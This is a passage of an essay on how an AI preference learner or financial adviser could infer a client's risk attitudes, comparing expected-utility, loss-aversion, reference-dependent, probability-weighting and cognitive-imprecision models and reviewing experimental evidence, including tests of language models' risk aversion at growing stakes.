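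A model's caution with its own resources didn't necessarily extend to other people's. In questions about a user's money, the larger Gemma model chose the CARA option 26 percent of the time after character training, compared with 21 percent before. The small increase could be welcome, because Forethought wants AIs to be cautious with the resources under their own control. Tie training raised the figure to 81 percent, and an adviser with an α of 0.01 might be too cautious for a user with a pension. Character training also had the unintended effect of making all four models favor immediate rewards more.

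### Formulas have right answers at every scale, and people may not

The labels in these experiments come from a formula rather than from people. The formula defines a right answer at $100 and at any larger sum, so the researchers can count how often a model gives it. A person's answers to small gambles don't define the right answers to larger ones. A learner that fits CARA to refusals of the $100/$110 flip and extrapolates perfectly would succeed by the standard of these experiments, yet it would put only $1,650 of the client's pension into shares.

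The Qwen3-8B results still give some reason to doubt that a neural preference learner, which has no CARA formula built in, will drop its small-stakes caution once the sums get large. Training on gambles of up to $100 changed the model's choices about vastly larger sums. The results don't show how a network trained on a real person's refusals would behave at large stakes, and research on human gambles addresses that question only indirectly.

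Most of that research uses small payments and tests its predictions at similar stakes. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which teams received people's choices in 210 gambling problems and predicted choices in 60 new ones. The winning entry combined machine learning with psychological theory, while the only entry with no psychological theory came 16th out of 20. But the new problems were drawn from the same space of possible problems as the old ones, and participants earned only about $11 on average.

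In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices between two gambles in almost 10,000 problems. They first trained a neural network that could learn any utility function but had to combine utilities and probabilities as expected utility theory does. The learned function showed diminishing marginal utility and treated gains and losses differently. This network predicted the majority's choice in 81 percent of unseen problems. A network without this restriction, in which the value of each gamble could depend on the other gamble, reached 85 percent.

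A simpler model did almost as well by switching between two utility functions, one of them clearly loss averse. The largest payoff, the smallest payoff and the variability of the outcomes best predicted which function it used. If people do something similar, the utility curve that describes their choices changes with the sums on offer, so a curve learned from one range may not fit another. Peterson and colleagues' unseen problems came from the same experiment, so they didn't test this at high stakes.

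Predictors can also fail when the participants change, even if the stakes stay much the same. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, 2024) trained networks on an older laboratory dataset and on the online data of Peterson and colleagues, then tested each network on both. The network trained on the laboratory data predicted the share of people who would choose a gamble with a typical error of 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems, but 17 on the online ones. A network trained only on the online data was typically off by 11 points on new online problems and 14 on the laboratory test problems.

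The main difference between the laboratory and online data seems to be noise. When one gamble was better than the other in every respect, online participants' choices were closer to an even split than laboratory participants' choices. Thomas and colleagues adjusted the laboratory network by assuming that some online participants guessed and the rest answered less consistently. This cut its error on the online data from 17 points to 12 and accounted for more than half of the discrepancy. An adviser that learned from inattentive customers and treated their errors as preferences would carry those errors into larger decisions.

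Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) come closer to a test at new stakes in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, because the lotteries in their data differ from study to study. They gathered certainty equivalents from 44 groups of participants, fitted each model to one group and used it to predict another group's certainty equivalents. The two economic models were expected utility, with a CRRA curve applied to the payoffs, and cumulative prospect theory. The other two were flexible machine-learning methods, one of them a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

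In 38 of the 44 groups, the flexible methods predicted new choices by the same group slightly better than both economic models did. They were less reliable at predicting choices by other groups. Andrews and colleagues divided each model's error by the lowest error any method achieved when fitted to the new group itself. The middle 90 percent of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest.

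When Andrews and colleagues looked only at groups that had faced the same lotteries, the difference almost vanished. Unfamiliar lotteries therefore seem to reduce the flexible methods' accuracy more than unfamiliar people do. One possible reason is that a random forest predicts by averaging certainty equivalents from its training data, so a forest trained on lotteries with prizes up to $100 cannot predict that anyone would value a gamble at more than $100. A CRRA curve applied to payoffs has no such limit. If every prize is a thousand times as large, so is the predicted certainty equivalent, which is at least a reasonable first guess.

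Training on more kinds of behaviour may help with unfamiliar tasks. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), which introduces the model Centaur, criticises prospect theory for not explaining how people learn, plan or explore, and aims for a single model of all of these. But training on varied tasks does not make up for a lack of varied stakes, and a model trained on psychological experiments learns mainly from people who had little to lose.

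### How current models respond as payoffs grow

Language models that nobody has deliberately trained to be cautious also have risk attitudes, and these can change with the stakes. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with an even chance of paying half or one and a half times its average value. They raised that average in steps from $10 to $10 million and tested 41 sure amounts at each step, repeating every question 50 times. They worked out each model's certainty equivalent from the answers.

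Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4 percent of risk neutrality throughout, while four commercial models became more risk-averse. The table gives the risk premium as an approximate percentage of the gamble's average value.

| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 24 |

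Even a careful test at one scale can reveal little about a model's attitude to risk at other scales. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol was almost exactly risk-neutral about a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, and its answers barely changed when the researchers reworded the question. From that result alone, an evaluator could easily have concluded that the model always maximises the average payoff.

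Mikaelson and colleagues don't know why the commercial models behave this way. The models may imitate people, who became more risk averse in proportion to the stakes in an experiment with real payments, or their safety training may have taught them to take more care when more is at risk. The gambles were hypothetical, so the models might behave differently when they manage real money. Still, the researchers warn that someone might test a model with $1,000 of investments and then hand over their retirement savings, expecting the same attitude to risk.

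Neither standard formula predicts the change. At the lowest stakes, Claude Opus 5 values a gamble between $5 and $15 at about $9.50, which gives an α of roughly 0.04. With that α, CARA predicts a certainty equivalent of $5,000,017 for a gamble between $5 million and $15 million. CRRA, applied to the payoffs alone, predicts $9.5 million. The model's actual certainty equivalent was about $8.5 million.

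## Reference-dependent and first-order models as replacements

A smooth utility function of final wealth cannot produce both obvious caution about $100 bets and moderate caution about $100,000 bets, because its risk premium for small bets grows with the square of their size. A model can produce both if its premium grows only in proportion to the bet. Several theories of choice have this property, and a preference learner could use any of them as its *learning target*, the model of the person whose parameters it estimates and then acts on.

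### How fast the premium shrinks

Segal and Spivak (1990), in *First order versus second order risk aversion*, distinguished the two patterns. Take a bet that pays zero on average, multiply all its payoffs by t, and ask what premium a person would pay to avoid it. Under *second-order risk aversion*, the premium shrinks with t², so a bet one tenth the size has a hundredth of the premium. Under *first-order risk aversion*, it shrinks with t itself, so the smaller bet has a tenth of the premium. If σ is the bet's standard deviation, the formulas for small bets are

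second order: premium ≈ ½·r(w)·σ²

first order: premium ≈ k·σ

The second-order formula is Pratt's. *'First-order' risk aversion and the equity premium puzzle* (Epstein and Zin, 1990) derives the first-order formula for bets with two outcomes, where k depends on the odds but not on the size of the bet.

Loss aversion is the simplest way to get a first-order premium. Suppose a person values a gain of x dollars at x and a loss of x dollars at −λx, with λ above 1. An even bet to lose L or gain G is worth ½(G − λL) to them, while its average payoff is ½(G − L). If they are willing to take the bet, the premium is the difference, ½(λ − 1)·L. With a λ of 1.1, the person is indifferent to the $100/$110 flip, like the CARA agent with an α of 0.000908. The table compares the two at other stakes.

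| Even bet | Average gain | Premium under CARA | Premium with λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lose $10 / gain $11 | $0.50 | $0.05 | $0.50 |
| lose $100 / gain $110 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| lose $1,000 / gain $1,100 | $50 | $439 | $50 |
| lose $10,000 / gain $11,000 | $500 | $9,737 | $500 |

The CARA agent wants to take the $10 bet but would pay over $9,000 to avoid the $10,000 one, while the loss-averse agent is indifferent to all four bets.

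The loss-averse agent's value function has a kink where gains turn into losses. Segal and Spivak (1996), in *First-order risk aversion and non-differentiability*, prove that first-order risk aversion always involves this kind of non-smoothness. The kinked utility function of final wealth described earlier explains refusals only near one level of wealth. Epstein and Zin point out that an increasing, concave function can have kinks at only countably many points. A model of someone who keeps refusing small gambles as their wealth changes needs a kink that moves with their wealth.

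Epstein and Zin wanted to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets. Between 1889 and 1978, American shares returned nearly 7 percent a year after inflation, while debt returned 0.8 percent. In models with second-order risk aversion, the premium on shares depends on the variance of total consumption, which is so small that these models need a γ of 20 to 30 to perform fairly well. First-order risk aversion helps because it makes the premium depend on the standard deviation, which is much larger. It allowed Epstein and Zin to combine a premium of 1.6 percentage points with a safe return of about 2.6 percent, which is an improvement but leaves most of the historical gap of six points unexplained.

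### The running example with loss aversion

With a λ of 1.1, the person with $300,000 is indifferent to the $100/$110 flip. If the learner estimates a λ of 1.2 and counts gains and losses from present wealth, the flip's value is ½·110 − ½·120 = −5, so the agent refuses it. The agent requires a prize of at least $120 to risk $100, and at least $1,200 to risk $1,000. The CARA agent would refuse to risk $1,000 for a prize of any size.

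The insurance advice also becomes reasonable. Someone facing a 1 percent chance of losing $50,000 compares a certain loss of the premium P with a possible loss of $50,000. Both are losses and carry the same weight:

1.2·P = 0.01·1.2·50,000, so P = $500

The agent pays exactly the average loss, where the CARA agent would pay $44,900.

With larger sums the fit fails in the opposite direction, and the agent takes too much risk. Offered an even chance of gaining $370,000 or losing the client's entire $300,000, including the house and pension, it computes ½·370,000 − ½·360,000 = $5,000 and accepts. To risk half the client's wealth on a coin flip, it asks for a prize of $180,000, whereas someone with logarithmic utility would ask for $300,000. Under logarithmic utility, the prize needed to risk L dollars out of a wealth of w is L·w/(w − L), which rises without limit as L approaches w. Both agents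 ask for $60,000 to risk $50,000, one sixth of the client's wealth. The loss-averse agent is more cautious than the logarithmic one when the possible loss is smaller than that, and bolder when it is larger.

It also makes investing in shares an all-or-nothing choice. Suppose the agent measures gains and losses relative to what bonds would have paid, and the difference between the yearly returns on shares and bonds has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The agent then holds no shares if they beat bonds by less than about 1.5 percentage points a year on average, but above that threshold it puts the whole pension into shares and would borrow to buy more. With the 6-point average advantage assumed earlier, the advice is therefore as reckless as that of the coherent risk measures.

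### A kink for small sums and curvature for large ones

Each model fails where the other does well, so the obvious remedy is to combine them. The combined agent accepts an even bet if

u(w + G) − u(w) > λ·[u(w) − u(w − L)]

where u is a smooth concave function of wealth. For small bets u is nearly straight and λ determines the choice. For large ones the curvature of u matters as well. The table uses a λ of 1.2 and gives the prize each agent demands.

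| Possible loss on a coin flip | Kink only | Logarithmic utility only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $120 | $100.03 | $120 |
| $10,000 | $12,000 | $10,345 | $12,456 |
| $50,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $73,400 |
| $150,000 | $180,000 | $300,000 | $389,200 |
| $300,000 | $360,000 | No prize is enough | No prize is enough |

The combined agent refuses the $100/$110 flip, will not bet everything the client owns, and pays $546 for the insurance, the same amount as under logarithmic utility alone.

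The curvature has to come from evidence about large decisions. A person without a kink would risk half their wealth for $300,000 if γ is 1, which is logarithmic utility, but no prize would be enough if γ is 2. In the estimates Kőszegi and Rabin collect, data on how people adjust their work to their income put γ below 2, hypothetical gambles over lifetime wealth gave an average of about 5, and data on how long people stay unemployed gave about 7. These are far below the 272 that the coin flip requires, but they leave a wide range for an individual client.

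The learner also has to estimate the kink and the curvature together. Suppose a client says they would need $300,000 to risk half their wealth. A learner that assumes no kink infers a γ of 1. If it assumes a λ of 1.2 instead, the fitted γ solves 2^(1−γ) = 1.2, which gives about 0.74, because the kink already explains some of the client's caution. A designer who takes γ from one study and λ from another may count the same caution twice, as in the table, where the combined agent demands $389,200.

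### Other sources of the kink

So far the *reference point*, the level from which a person counts gains and losses, has been the status quo. That works for bets that mix gains with losses but not for much ordinary insurance. Kőszegi and Rabin describe American homeowners who paid about $100 a year to lower their deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves, from $1,000 to $500. About 5 percent made a claim in any year, so the extra cover was worth roughly $25. Measured from the status quo, the fee and the repair bill are both losses, so λ cancels out. Someone who weighs losses in proportion to their size would therefore pay at most $25, however loss averse they are.

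Kőszegi and Rabin propose that people measure outcomes against what they recently expected. An employee who expected a salary of $100,000 experiences $90,000 as a loss, even if it is a raise. Someone who has budgeted for an insurance premium doesn't experience paying it as a loss, but does experience an uninsured accident as one. For example, a person might face a 50 percent chance of having to pay $100 and be able to insure against it for $55. If they expected to pay nothing, they compare a sure loss of $55 with an average loss of $50 and decline. If they expected to buy the insurance, they see going without it as an even chance of saving $55 or losing another $45, so they buy it if losses count twice as much as gains.

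When λ is 1.2, planning the purchase raises the highest premium the client would accept, for insurance against a 1 percent chance of losing $50,000, from $500 to about $599. A change of this size is too small to explain the homeowners' choices, because the model still predicts that they would pay only about $30 for the lower deductible. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that their theory leaves out people's tendency to give unlikely events too much weight.

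Probability weighting can itself produce first-order risk aversion, without any reference point. In the version Epstein and Zin use, a person gives the worse of two outcomes a weight of g(p) in place of its probability p, and

k = (g(p) − p) / √(p(1 − p))

One form of probability weighting sets the weight on a loss, g(p), equal to its probability p raised to a power below 1. With a power of 0.874, a 50 percent chance of losing gets a weight of 54.5 percent, so the person needs a possible gain of $120 to risk $100. The same power turns a 1 percent chance into 1.8 percent, and the most the person would pay for insurance becomes $891. If value is linear in money, this person would also stake everything on a 50 percent chance of winning $360,000, so probability weighting, like loss aversion, needs added curvature.

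Probability weighting has a calibration problem of its own. In *Is There a Plausible Theory for Decision under Risk?*, Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues (2008) construct 19 choices between two gambles. The first gamble pays $40 with a probability that rises from 5 to 95 percent in 5-point steps, and otherwise pays nothing. The second takes 5 percentage points of probability from each of those outcomes and moves them to a $10 prize, which lowers the average payoff by $1. Suppose someone who values money linearly always takes the second gamble. Each 5-point rise in the chance of winning must then add at least three times as much weight as the one before. Over ten steps this compounds to a factor of at least 3¹⁰, or 59,049, so the upper half of the probability scale has at least 59,049 times the weight of the lower half. This person must prefer a sure $100 to an even chance of $5.9 million or nothing.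 As with Rabin's theorem, the conclusion depends on the person choosing this way in all 19 cases, and one refused coin flip does not establish that.

A learner may be unable to tell loss aversion from probability weighting. In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, a person who commits to a gamble well in advance comes to expect its outcomes, and each outcome then feels like a gain or a loss compared with the others. With straight-line values and two outcomes, the theory amounts to giving the worse one a weight of

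p + κ·p(1 − p)

where κ measures the strength of loss aversion. This is a probability weight in all but name. Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016), in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, prove a general version of the overlap: as long as the person never prefers a clearly worse gamble, this form of the theory is a special case of rank-dependent utility, the standard theory of probability weighting. The choices it explains therefore cannot show whether a client dreads disappointment or distorts the odds.

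The condition in that result matters because a person with κ above 1 turns down a small free chance of winning money, since hoping for it would make the likely disappointment worse. Kőszegi and Rabin consider such strong loss aversion plausible, and find some experimental support for choices of this kind. An adviser that copied this preference would turn down free lottery tickets on a client's behalf. The problem does not arise in the running example, where matching the λ of 1.2 requires a κ of only 0.18.

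### Choosing the reference point in a new decision

Suppose the client owns shares in a start-up that will be worth either $100,000 or nothing, with equal probability, and a buyer offers $48,000 for them. The adviser has learned that λ is 1.2 and uses straight-line values. If the client's reference point is that the shares are worth nothing, no outcome is a loss, so only averages matter and the adviser keeps the shares. If the client has come to count on the $48,000, keeping the shares means an even chance of gaining $52,000 or losing $48,000. The loss counts as $57,600, which is more than the gain, so the adviser sells. If the client already thinks of the shares as worth $100,000, no outcome is a gain, so only averages matter again and the adviser keeps the shares.

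All three descriptions fit a client who refuses the $100/$110 flip. In small bets the reference point is fairly obvious, since people usually compare the result with the money they have now. Those choices can reveal λ, but they contain no information about which reference point the client will use in an unfamiliar decision. A designer who programs an adviser to use the current balance there is extrapolating, much like one who chooses CARA for sums outside the learner's data.

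Kőszegi and Rabin show that their whole theory, including the shape of the gain-loss part, can in principle be identified from a person's choices. The experimenter first offers gambles in which the person learns the outcome immediately but receives the money later. By the time the money arrives, the person expects it, so the theory predicts that only the ordinary utility of wealth will affect these choices. The experimenter then offers gambles that the person must commit to early, which shows how much worse a loss feels than an equal gain. Finally, the experimenter tells the person to expect a fixed sum and, with a tiny probability, surprises them with a choice. These surprise choices make it possible to measure the feelings of gain and loss separately.

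Such a procedure is feasible in a laboratory but hard to reproduce in an app that has little information about its user's recent expectations. The procedure also assumes that people form accurate expectations. Most preference questionnaires come closest to the surprise condition, because people don't know the questions in advance. Kőszegi and Rabin warn that such measurements will often understate people's aversion to small risks they anticipate, including many that they insure.

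They also give a reason to worry less about the reference point when the stakes are very large. In their model, total utility is

m(w) + μ(m(w) − m(r))

where m is the ordinary utility of wealth, r is the expected level and μ adds the feeling of gain or loss. In a worked example, m is 10,000 times the logarithm of wealth and μ is a square-root function that weighs losses three times as heavily as gains. The table gives the premium for three coin flips that move a wealth of $1 million up or down by the same amount. A negative number means that the person would pay to keep the risk.

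| What the person expected | ±$100 | ±$10,000 | ±$500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000, so the choice is a surprise | $9 | $432 | $132,246 |
| $1,000,100, so the choice is a surprise | −$33 | $397 | $132,244 |
| $1,010,000, so the choice is a surprise | about $0 | −$712 | $132,028 |
| The choice itself, made at the last moment | $48 | $757 | $138,502 |
| The choice itself, made well in advance | $71 | $757 | $138,502 |

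At $100 and $10,000, the reference point can determine whether the person avoids or seeks risk, but at $500,000 it changes the premium by only about 5 percent. The square root flattens out for large gains and losses, so the logarithm determines almost all of the premium.

This property is attractive in a learning target because the reference point matters least in the decisions where a mistake would cost the most. But it depends on the assumption that feelings of gain and loss level off. With the straight-line values of the running example, the reference point matters just as much at $500,000 as at $100. Even in Kőszegi and Rabin's example, the reference point still affects decisions involving around $10,000, such as buying a car or choosing a health plan.

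A theory from July 2026 attempts to derive both the reference point and its fading influence. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*, keeps the true probabilities and scores a gamble as

(average utility of its gains) − (1/λ)·(average disutility of its losses)

Here a higher λ means losses count for less, the opposite of its meaning elsewhere. The reference point is the outcome that maximises a similar score, so a learner would not have to know what the client expected. λ rises as the possible outcomes spread further apart, which lowers the weight on losses. Charles-Cadogan proves that, in this model, someone who refuses small bets will still risk a fixed larger loss if the prize is big enough. In an exploratory fit to 250 choice problems, the reference point was near zero and fell as the range of payoffs widened.

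Charles-Cadogan states openly that the fading weight is an axiom of the theory. The theorem about small bets is also weaker than it may sound, because it starts from the refusal of fair bets, with equal gains and losses. A person with logarithmic utility refuses those too, without any absurd consequences. Rabin's puzzle concerns favourable bets, and a fixed loss weight of 1.2 already resolves it. For an adviser, a fading weight could make things worse, since the kink-only agent was too bold with large sums. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, the ordinary utility of wealth still accounts for the whole of a large loss after the feeling of loss has levelled off, whereas in Charles-Cadogan's model losses enter only through the term that fades.

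### What the theorem rules out

If someone refuses a small favourable bet over a wide range of wealth but is not absurdly cautious with large sums, Rabin's theorem rules out expected utility with a concave function of final wealth as the explanation. It doesn't identify the actual explanation. The person may weigh losses more heavily than gains, distort probabilities, doubt that the coin is fair, or care about winnings instead of wealth. When the loss-averse and probability-weighting models above are matched to the same demand of $120 for risking $100, they give prices for the insurance ranging from $500 to $891. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one of these models, so Rabin's preference for loss aversion has to rest on other evidence.

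The alternatives can also be vulnerable to the calibration argument. Safra and Segal extend it to many theories that drop expected utility but keep final wealth, provided they are smooth and meet certain conditions on how risk aversion changes between gambles. They give an example of a theory that escapes because it has a kink. It rejects every even bet to lose $100 for a gain below $200, but accepts any even bet whose gain is more than twice the loss. Cox and Sadiraj's earlier example of sure gains shows that the argument also applies to concave value functions of gains. Even a kink loses its effect if people take their other risks into account, because a small bet then rarely decides whether they end up with a gain or a loss. In Kőszegi and Rabin's example, an unavoidable risk of up to $1,000 either way cuts the premium for the ±$100 flip from $48 to 56 cents. Mu and colleagues prove a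 more general result that covers every theory in which people prefer a better chance of more money. Suppose a person's other wealth has a standard deviation of at least $1,997 and follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat thicker tails than the normal. Accepting the $100/$110 flip then raises their chance of ending up above any given level of wealth, so they must accept it under any of these theories, including those with a kink. For comparison, an investor with $100,000 in an index fund faces a standard deviation of around $15,000 over a year.

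A model needs *narrow framing* to explain such an investor's refusal, meaning that the person judges the flip alone and ignores the rest of their finances. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (Zhang, 2021) formalizes this. The person first converts each source of risk into its certainty equivalent and only then combines the results, so the index fund's movements no longer dilute the flip's risk. Each source can have its own utility function, and caution about a small gamble need not imply absurd caution about the rest of the person's wealth.

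Narrow framing makes it hard for an adviser to apply the loss aversion it infers from a client's choices. Suppose the adviser estimates a loss-aversion coefficient λ of 1.2 from coin flips that the client judged one at a time. If it applies that λ to the client's whole portfolio, it will accept the flips the client refused, because the portfolio's ordinary fluctuations are so much larger than the stakes that the kink at the reference point has little effect. If it judges each risk separately, it will reproduce the refusals but may also reject a set of small favourable bets that together carry little risk.

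## Why people refuse small favourable gambles

People may refuse a coin flip that wins $110 or loses $100 for several reasons. They may mind losing $100 more than they would enjoy winning $110. They may also have only a rough sense of the two sums, make a mistake in combining them, or judge the flip as if it were the only risk they faced. A preference learner should record the first reason as part of what the person wants and apply it wherever losses are possible. The other reasons describe how the person reached the decision, and may not apply in a pension review where the client has a calculator and a week to think.

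### The weight of a loss

An experiment at Erasmus University Rotterdam tested loss aversion against competing explanations. The participants were 77 students, most of them studying finance, who each received €10 for taking part. 88 percent of them refused a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or gaining €11.

The experimenters then tested whether distorted probabilities could explain the refusals. For each student, they measured the chance of winning at which a gamble's better and worse outcomes carried equal weight in the student's choices. This chance averaged 63 percent. At each student's own balancing chance, the distortion should cancel out and the €11 should outweigh the €10, but 74 percent still refused. This calculation assumes that people distort the chances of gains and losses in the same way. Without that assumption, the balancing chance averaged 52 percent, so there was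 little distortion to correct, and 87 percent refused. The students' utility for money was close to a straight line over these amounts, and their λ was about 2.

A final test presented the same outcomes in two ways. In one version, students received €11 and could then risk losing €10 to gain another €11. In the other, they received €1 and chose between a sure €10 and a gamble that paid €21 or nothing. In both versions, students who refused the gamble ended up with €11, and those who took it ended up with €1 or €22. The gamble was refused by 78 percent of students in the first version and 62 percent in the second. Any theory in which choices depend only on final wealth predicts the same figure for both.

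The experiment is good evidence that loss aversion contributes to Rabin's paradox. The evidence that nothing else contributes is weaker, so the experimenters' conclusion that loss aversion is the only cause seems too strong. Taking the loss out of the description lowered the share of cautious choices by 16 percentage points, but most students still took the sure €10 when they had nothing to lose. The stakes were also tiny, and only two students in each of the four sessions played one of their choices for real money.

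Estimates of λ vary between studies. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Someone with the mean λ would need a prize of $195.50 to risk $100. A Healthcare Economist blog post, *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024), compares this with two smaller meta-analyses. One covered 17 studies of financial lotteries and put λ at 1.31. The other covered 33 studies of consumers' brand choices and put it at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model. All these values are above the 1.1 needed to explain the refused flip, but they imply different choices on a flip to lose $100 or gain $150. A client with a λ of 1.31 would accept that flip, while one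 with a λ of 1.955 would refuse it.

Averages like these can also be a poor guide to the next client. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025) surveyed three representative samples of Americans, 3,000 people in total, using real payments. About half were loss tolerant, meaning they accepted gambles that lose money on average. For example, a client with a λ of 0.9 would accept a coin flip to lose $100 or gain $95. Experts had predicted that 70 to 90 percent of people would be loss averse, and earlier studies, mostly of students or laboratory volunteers, had found the same.

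Some of this tolerance could be carelessness, since anyone who answers at random will accept a few bad bets. Chapman and colleagues report in the working-paper version of their study that loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, which is consistent with this. But careless answers shouldn't predict much, and they found that people's attitudes to gains and losses predicted behaviour outside the survey better than standard measures of risk aversion did, and were about as stable over time. Loss-tolerant people were more likely to report recent gambling, to have suffered financial shocks and to keep a larger share of their assets in the stock market.

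This is the best reason to treat λ as a value for at least some people, and also a reason to estimate it for each client, starting from a wide range that extends well below 1. A learner that started from a λ of 1.955 and held firmly to it would wrongly assume that about half of Americans weigh losses more heavily than gains.

### Blurred amounts

Loss aversion cannot explain why 62 percent of the Rotterdam students preferred a sure €10 to a gamble that paid €21 or nothing. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) offers an explanation that needs neither loss aversion nor a curved utility function. In its model, people try to get as much money as possible on average but have only a rough sense of how large each sum is.

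The idea comes from research on judging quantities at a glance. People who look briefly at a cloud of dots can tell 10 from 15 much more easily than 100 from 105, because their errors grow in proportion to the number. Khaw and colleagues assume that people often judge sums of money the same way, even after reading the exact figures. In their model, a person perceives an amount x as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean ln x and standard deviation ν.

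People also have a sense of which amounts are usual, and a sensible person uses it to correct a rough impression. If the usual amounts have a standard deviation of σ on the same logarithmic scale, the best estimate lies only part of the way from the typical amount to the impression. The fraction is

b = σ²/(σ² + ν²)

Large sums therefore seem smaller than they are and small sums larger. A prize has to be well above the sure amount to be worth gambling for, so it loses more in the process. For a sure amount C and a prize X that comes with probability p, the person is equally likely to choose either when

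X/C = (1/p)^(1/b)

Suppose ν is a third of σ, so that b is 0.9. This person needs a prize of about $108, instead of the fair $100, to give up a sure $50 for an even chance of winning it. They need about $108,000 to give up a sure $50,000. The premium is about 8 percent of the fair prize in both cases, so the model predicts caution about small sums without absurd caution about large ones.

Khaw and colleagues tested this on 20 students at Columbia University, each of whom made several hundred choices between a sure amount and a 58 percent chance of a larger one. The sure amounts ran from $5.55 to $31.40, and the experimenters chose awkward figures to discourage mental arithmetic. If the model is right, the chance of gambling should depend only on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount. The curves for the six sure amounts did nearly coincide, although the one for $31.40 was somewhat out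 of line. For individual students, a single curve also predicted held-back choices much better than six separate ones. (That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because six curves have twelve parameters and can easily fit the noise in one student's answers.)

A sixfold range of stakes is a narrow basis for pension advice. In a later experiment, reported in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) asked people how much they would pay for lotteries. They found that the premium, as a proportion of the stakes, changed systematically with the size of the stakes, and in some cases even changed sign. A learner that applied the 8 percent to $50,000 would therefore be going beyond the evidence.

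The better evidence for the theory comes from how caution varies between people and situations. Khaw and colleagues report that people whose choices were more random also tended to be more averse to small risks. A replication by other researchers found the same, and also found that participants with a less precise sense of number were more cautious. Other experimenters have made people more cautious by giving them something else to keep in mind while they chose, which a stable taste for safety would not predict.

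However, the model does not readily explain why people refuse the coin flip itself. Its formula covers only gambles without losses. In a flip to lose $100 or gain $110, the outcomes are equally likely and the correction shrinks both sums in the same way, so if the same range of amounts seems usual for losses and gains, the $110 will seem larger more often than not. With a ν of 0.07, the value that Khaw and colleagues fitted to a participant in a 1951 experiment, the person would accept about 83 percent of the time. If the choice is instead described as a sure $100 against an even chance of $210 or nothing, a person with a b of 0.9 will usually refuse, because they need $216. Imprecision could therefore explain many of the cautious choices in the Rotterdam version without losses, but explaining those in the version with losses still seems to require loss aversion.

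If a client's caution comes from imprecision, the learner should treat it as perceptual error and record it in estimates of ν and σ rather than in the client's utility function. The standard logit model makes this difficult because it estimates caution and randomness separately. In the model of Khaw and colleagues, both come from ν, so wavering is some evidence that a client's caution is perceptual. A client who refuses the same bet ten times out of ten probably has some other reason.

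### The same mistakes without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether loss aversion would persist without risk. He described each lottery as a set of 100 boxes containing money. If 90 boxes contain $25 each and 10 are empty, opening one at random gives a 90 percent chance of $25. In what he calls the lottery's mirror, the participant receives the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. A mirror looks as complicated as a lottery, but anyone who values it at more or less than the average is making a mistake.

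To measure loss aversion, Oprea put a loss of $10 or $15 in half the boxes and asked how much the other half would have to contain before participants preferred the boxes to nothing. The answers implied a λ between 1.5 and nearly 2 for the lotteries, and were similar for the mirrors. Someone who turns down a mirror with losses of $10 in half the boxes and gains of $16 in the other half gives up a guaranteed $3.

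Oprea's main sample was 184 people recruited online, and several further versions of the experiment brought the total to 673. He estimated that loss aversion was about 80 percent as strong with mirrors as with lotteries. People who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to value lotteries further from their average payoff (the correlation was 0.62). This correlation included tasks with only gains or only losses, where participants overvalued unlikely payments and undervalued likely ones. Only 14 percent of participants showed these patterns with lotteries but not with mirrors. Oprea concludes that lottery choices reveal little about people's taste for risk or loss.

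Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) challenged this conclusion in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment*. They reanalysed the data and found that 75 percent of participants had made mistakes on the comprehension questions. The remaining quarter mostly valued mirrors correctly and still treated lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn adds on the research-methods blog Data Colada that 21 percent of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 90 percent chance of $25, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies.

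Confusion could look like a bias. Participants stated their values by choosing a row in a list of amounts, and someone who picks a row at random will, on average, land near the middle. For a 10 percent chance of $25, the middle is far above the correct $2.50, so random answers look like overvaluation of unlikely gains. They would also look like loss aversion if the middle of the list of gains were larger than the loss.

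Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to train participants, and that error rates dropped sharply as participants saw corrections. He also objects to the critics' use of medians. Even among people who made no training mistakes, the average valuation of the mirrors was clearly biased, and about three quarters of the errors were in the direction that prospect theory describes. Errors with mirrors also remained correlated with errors with lotteries in this group.

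These findings are compatible. The median describes a typical careful participant, who values a mirror correctly, while the average also reflects a sizeable minority who don't. An adviser mainly needs to know which kind of person the client is, and neither statistic shows this. It is also unclear whether the pattern appears in simpler tasks. Oprea mentions an experiment by Vieider in which people chose between two options and treated lotteries and mirrors almost identically, but Simonsohn describes a two-option experiment by Wu that found large differences between the two.

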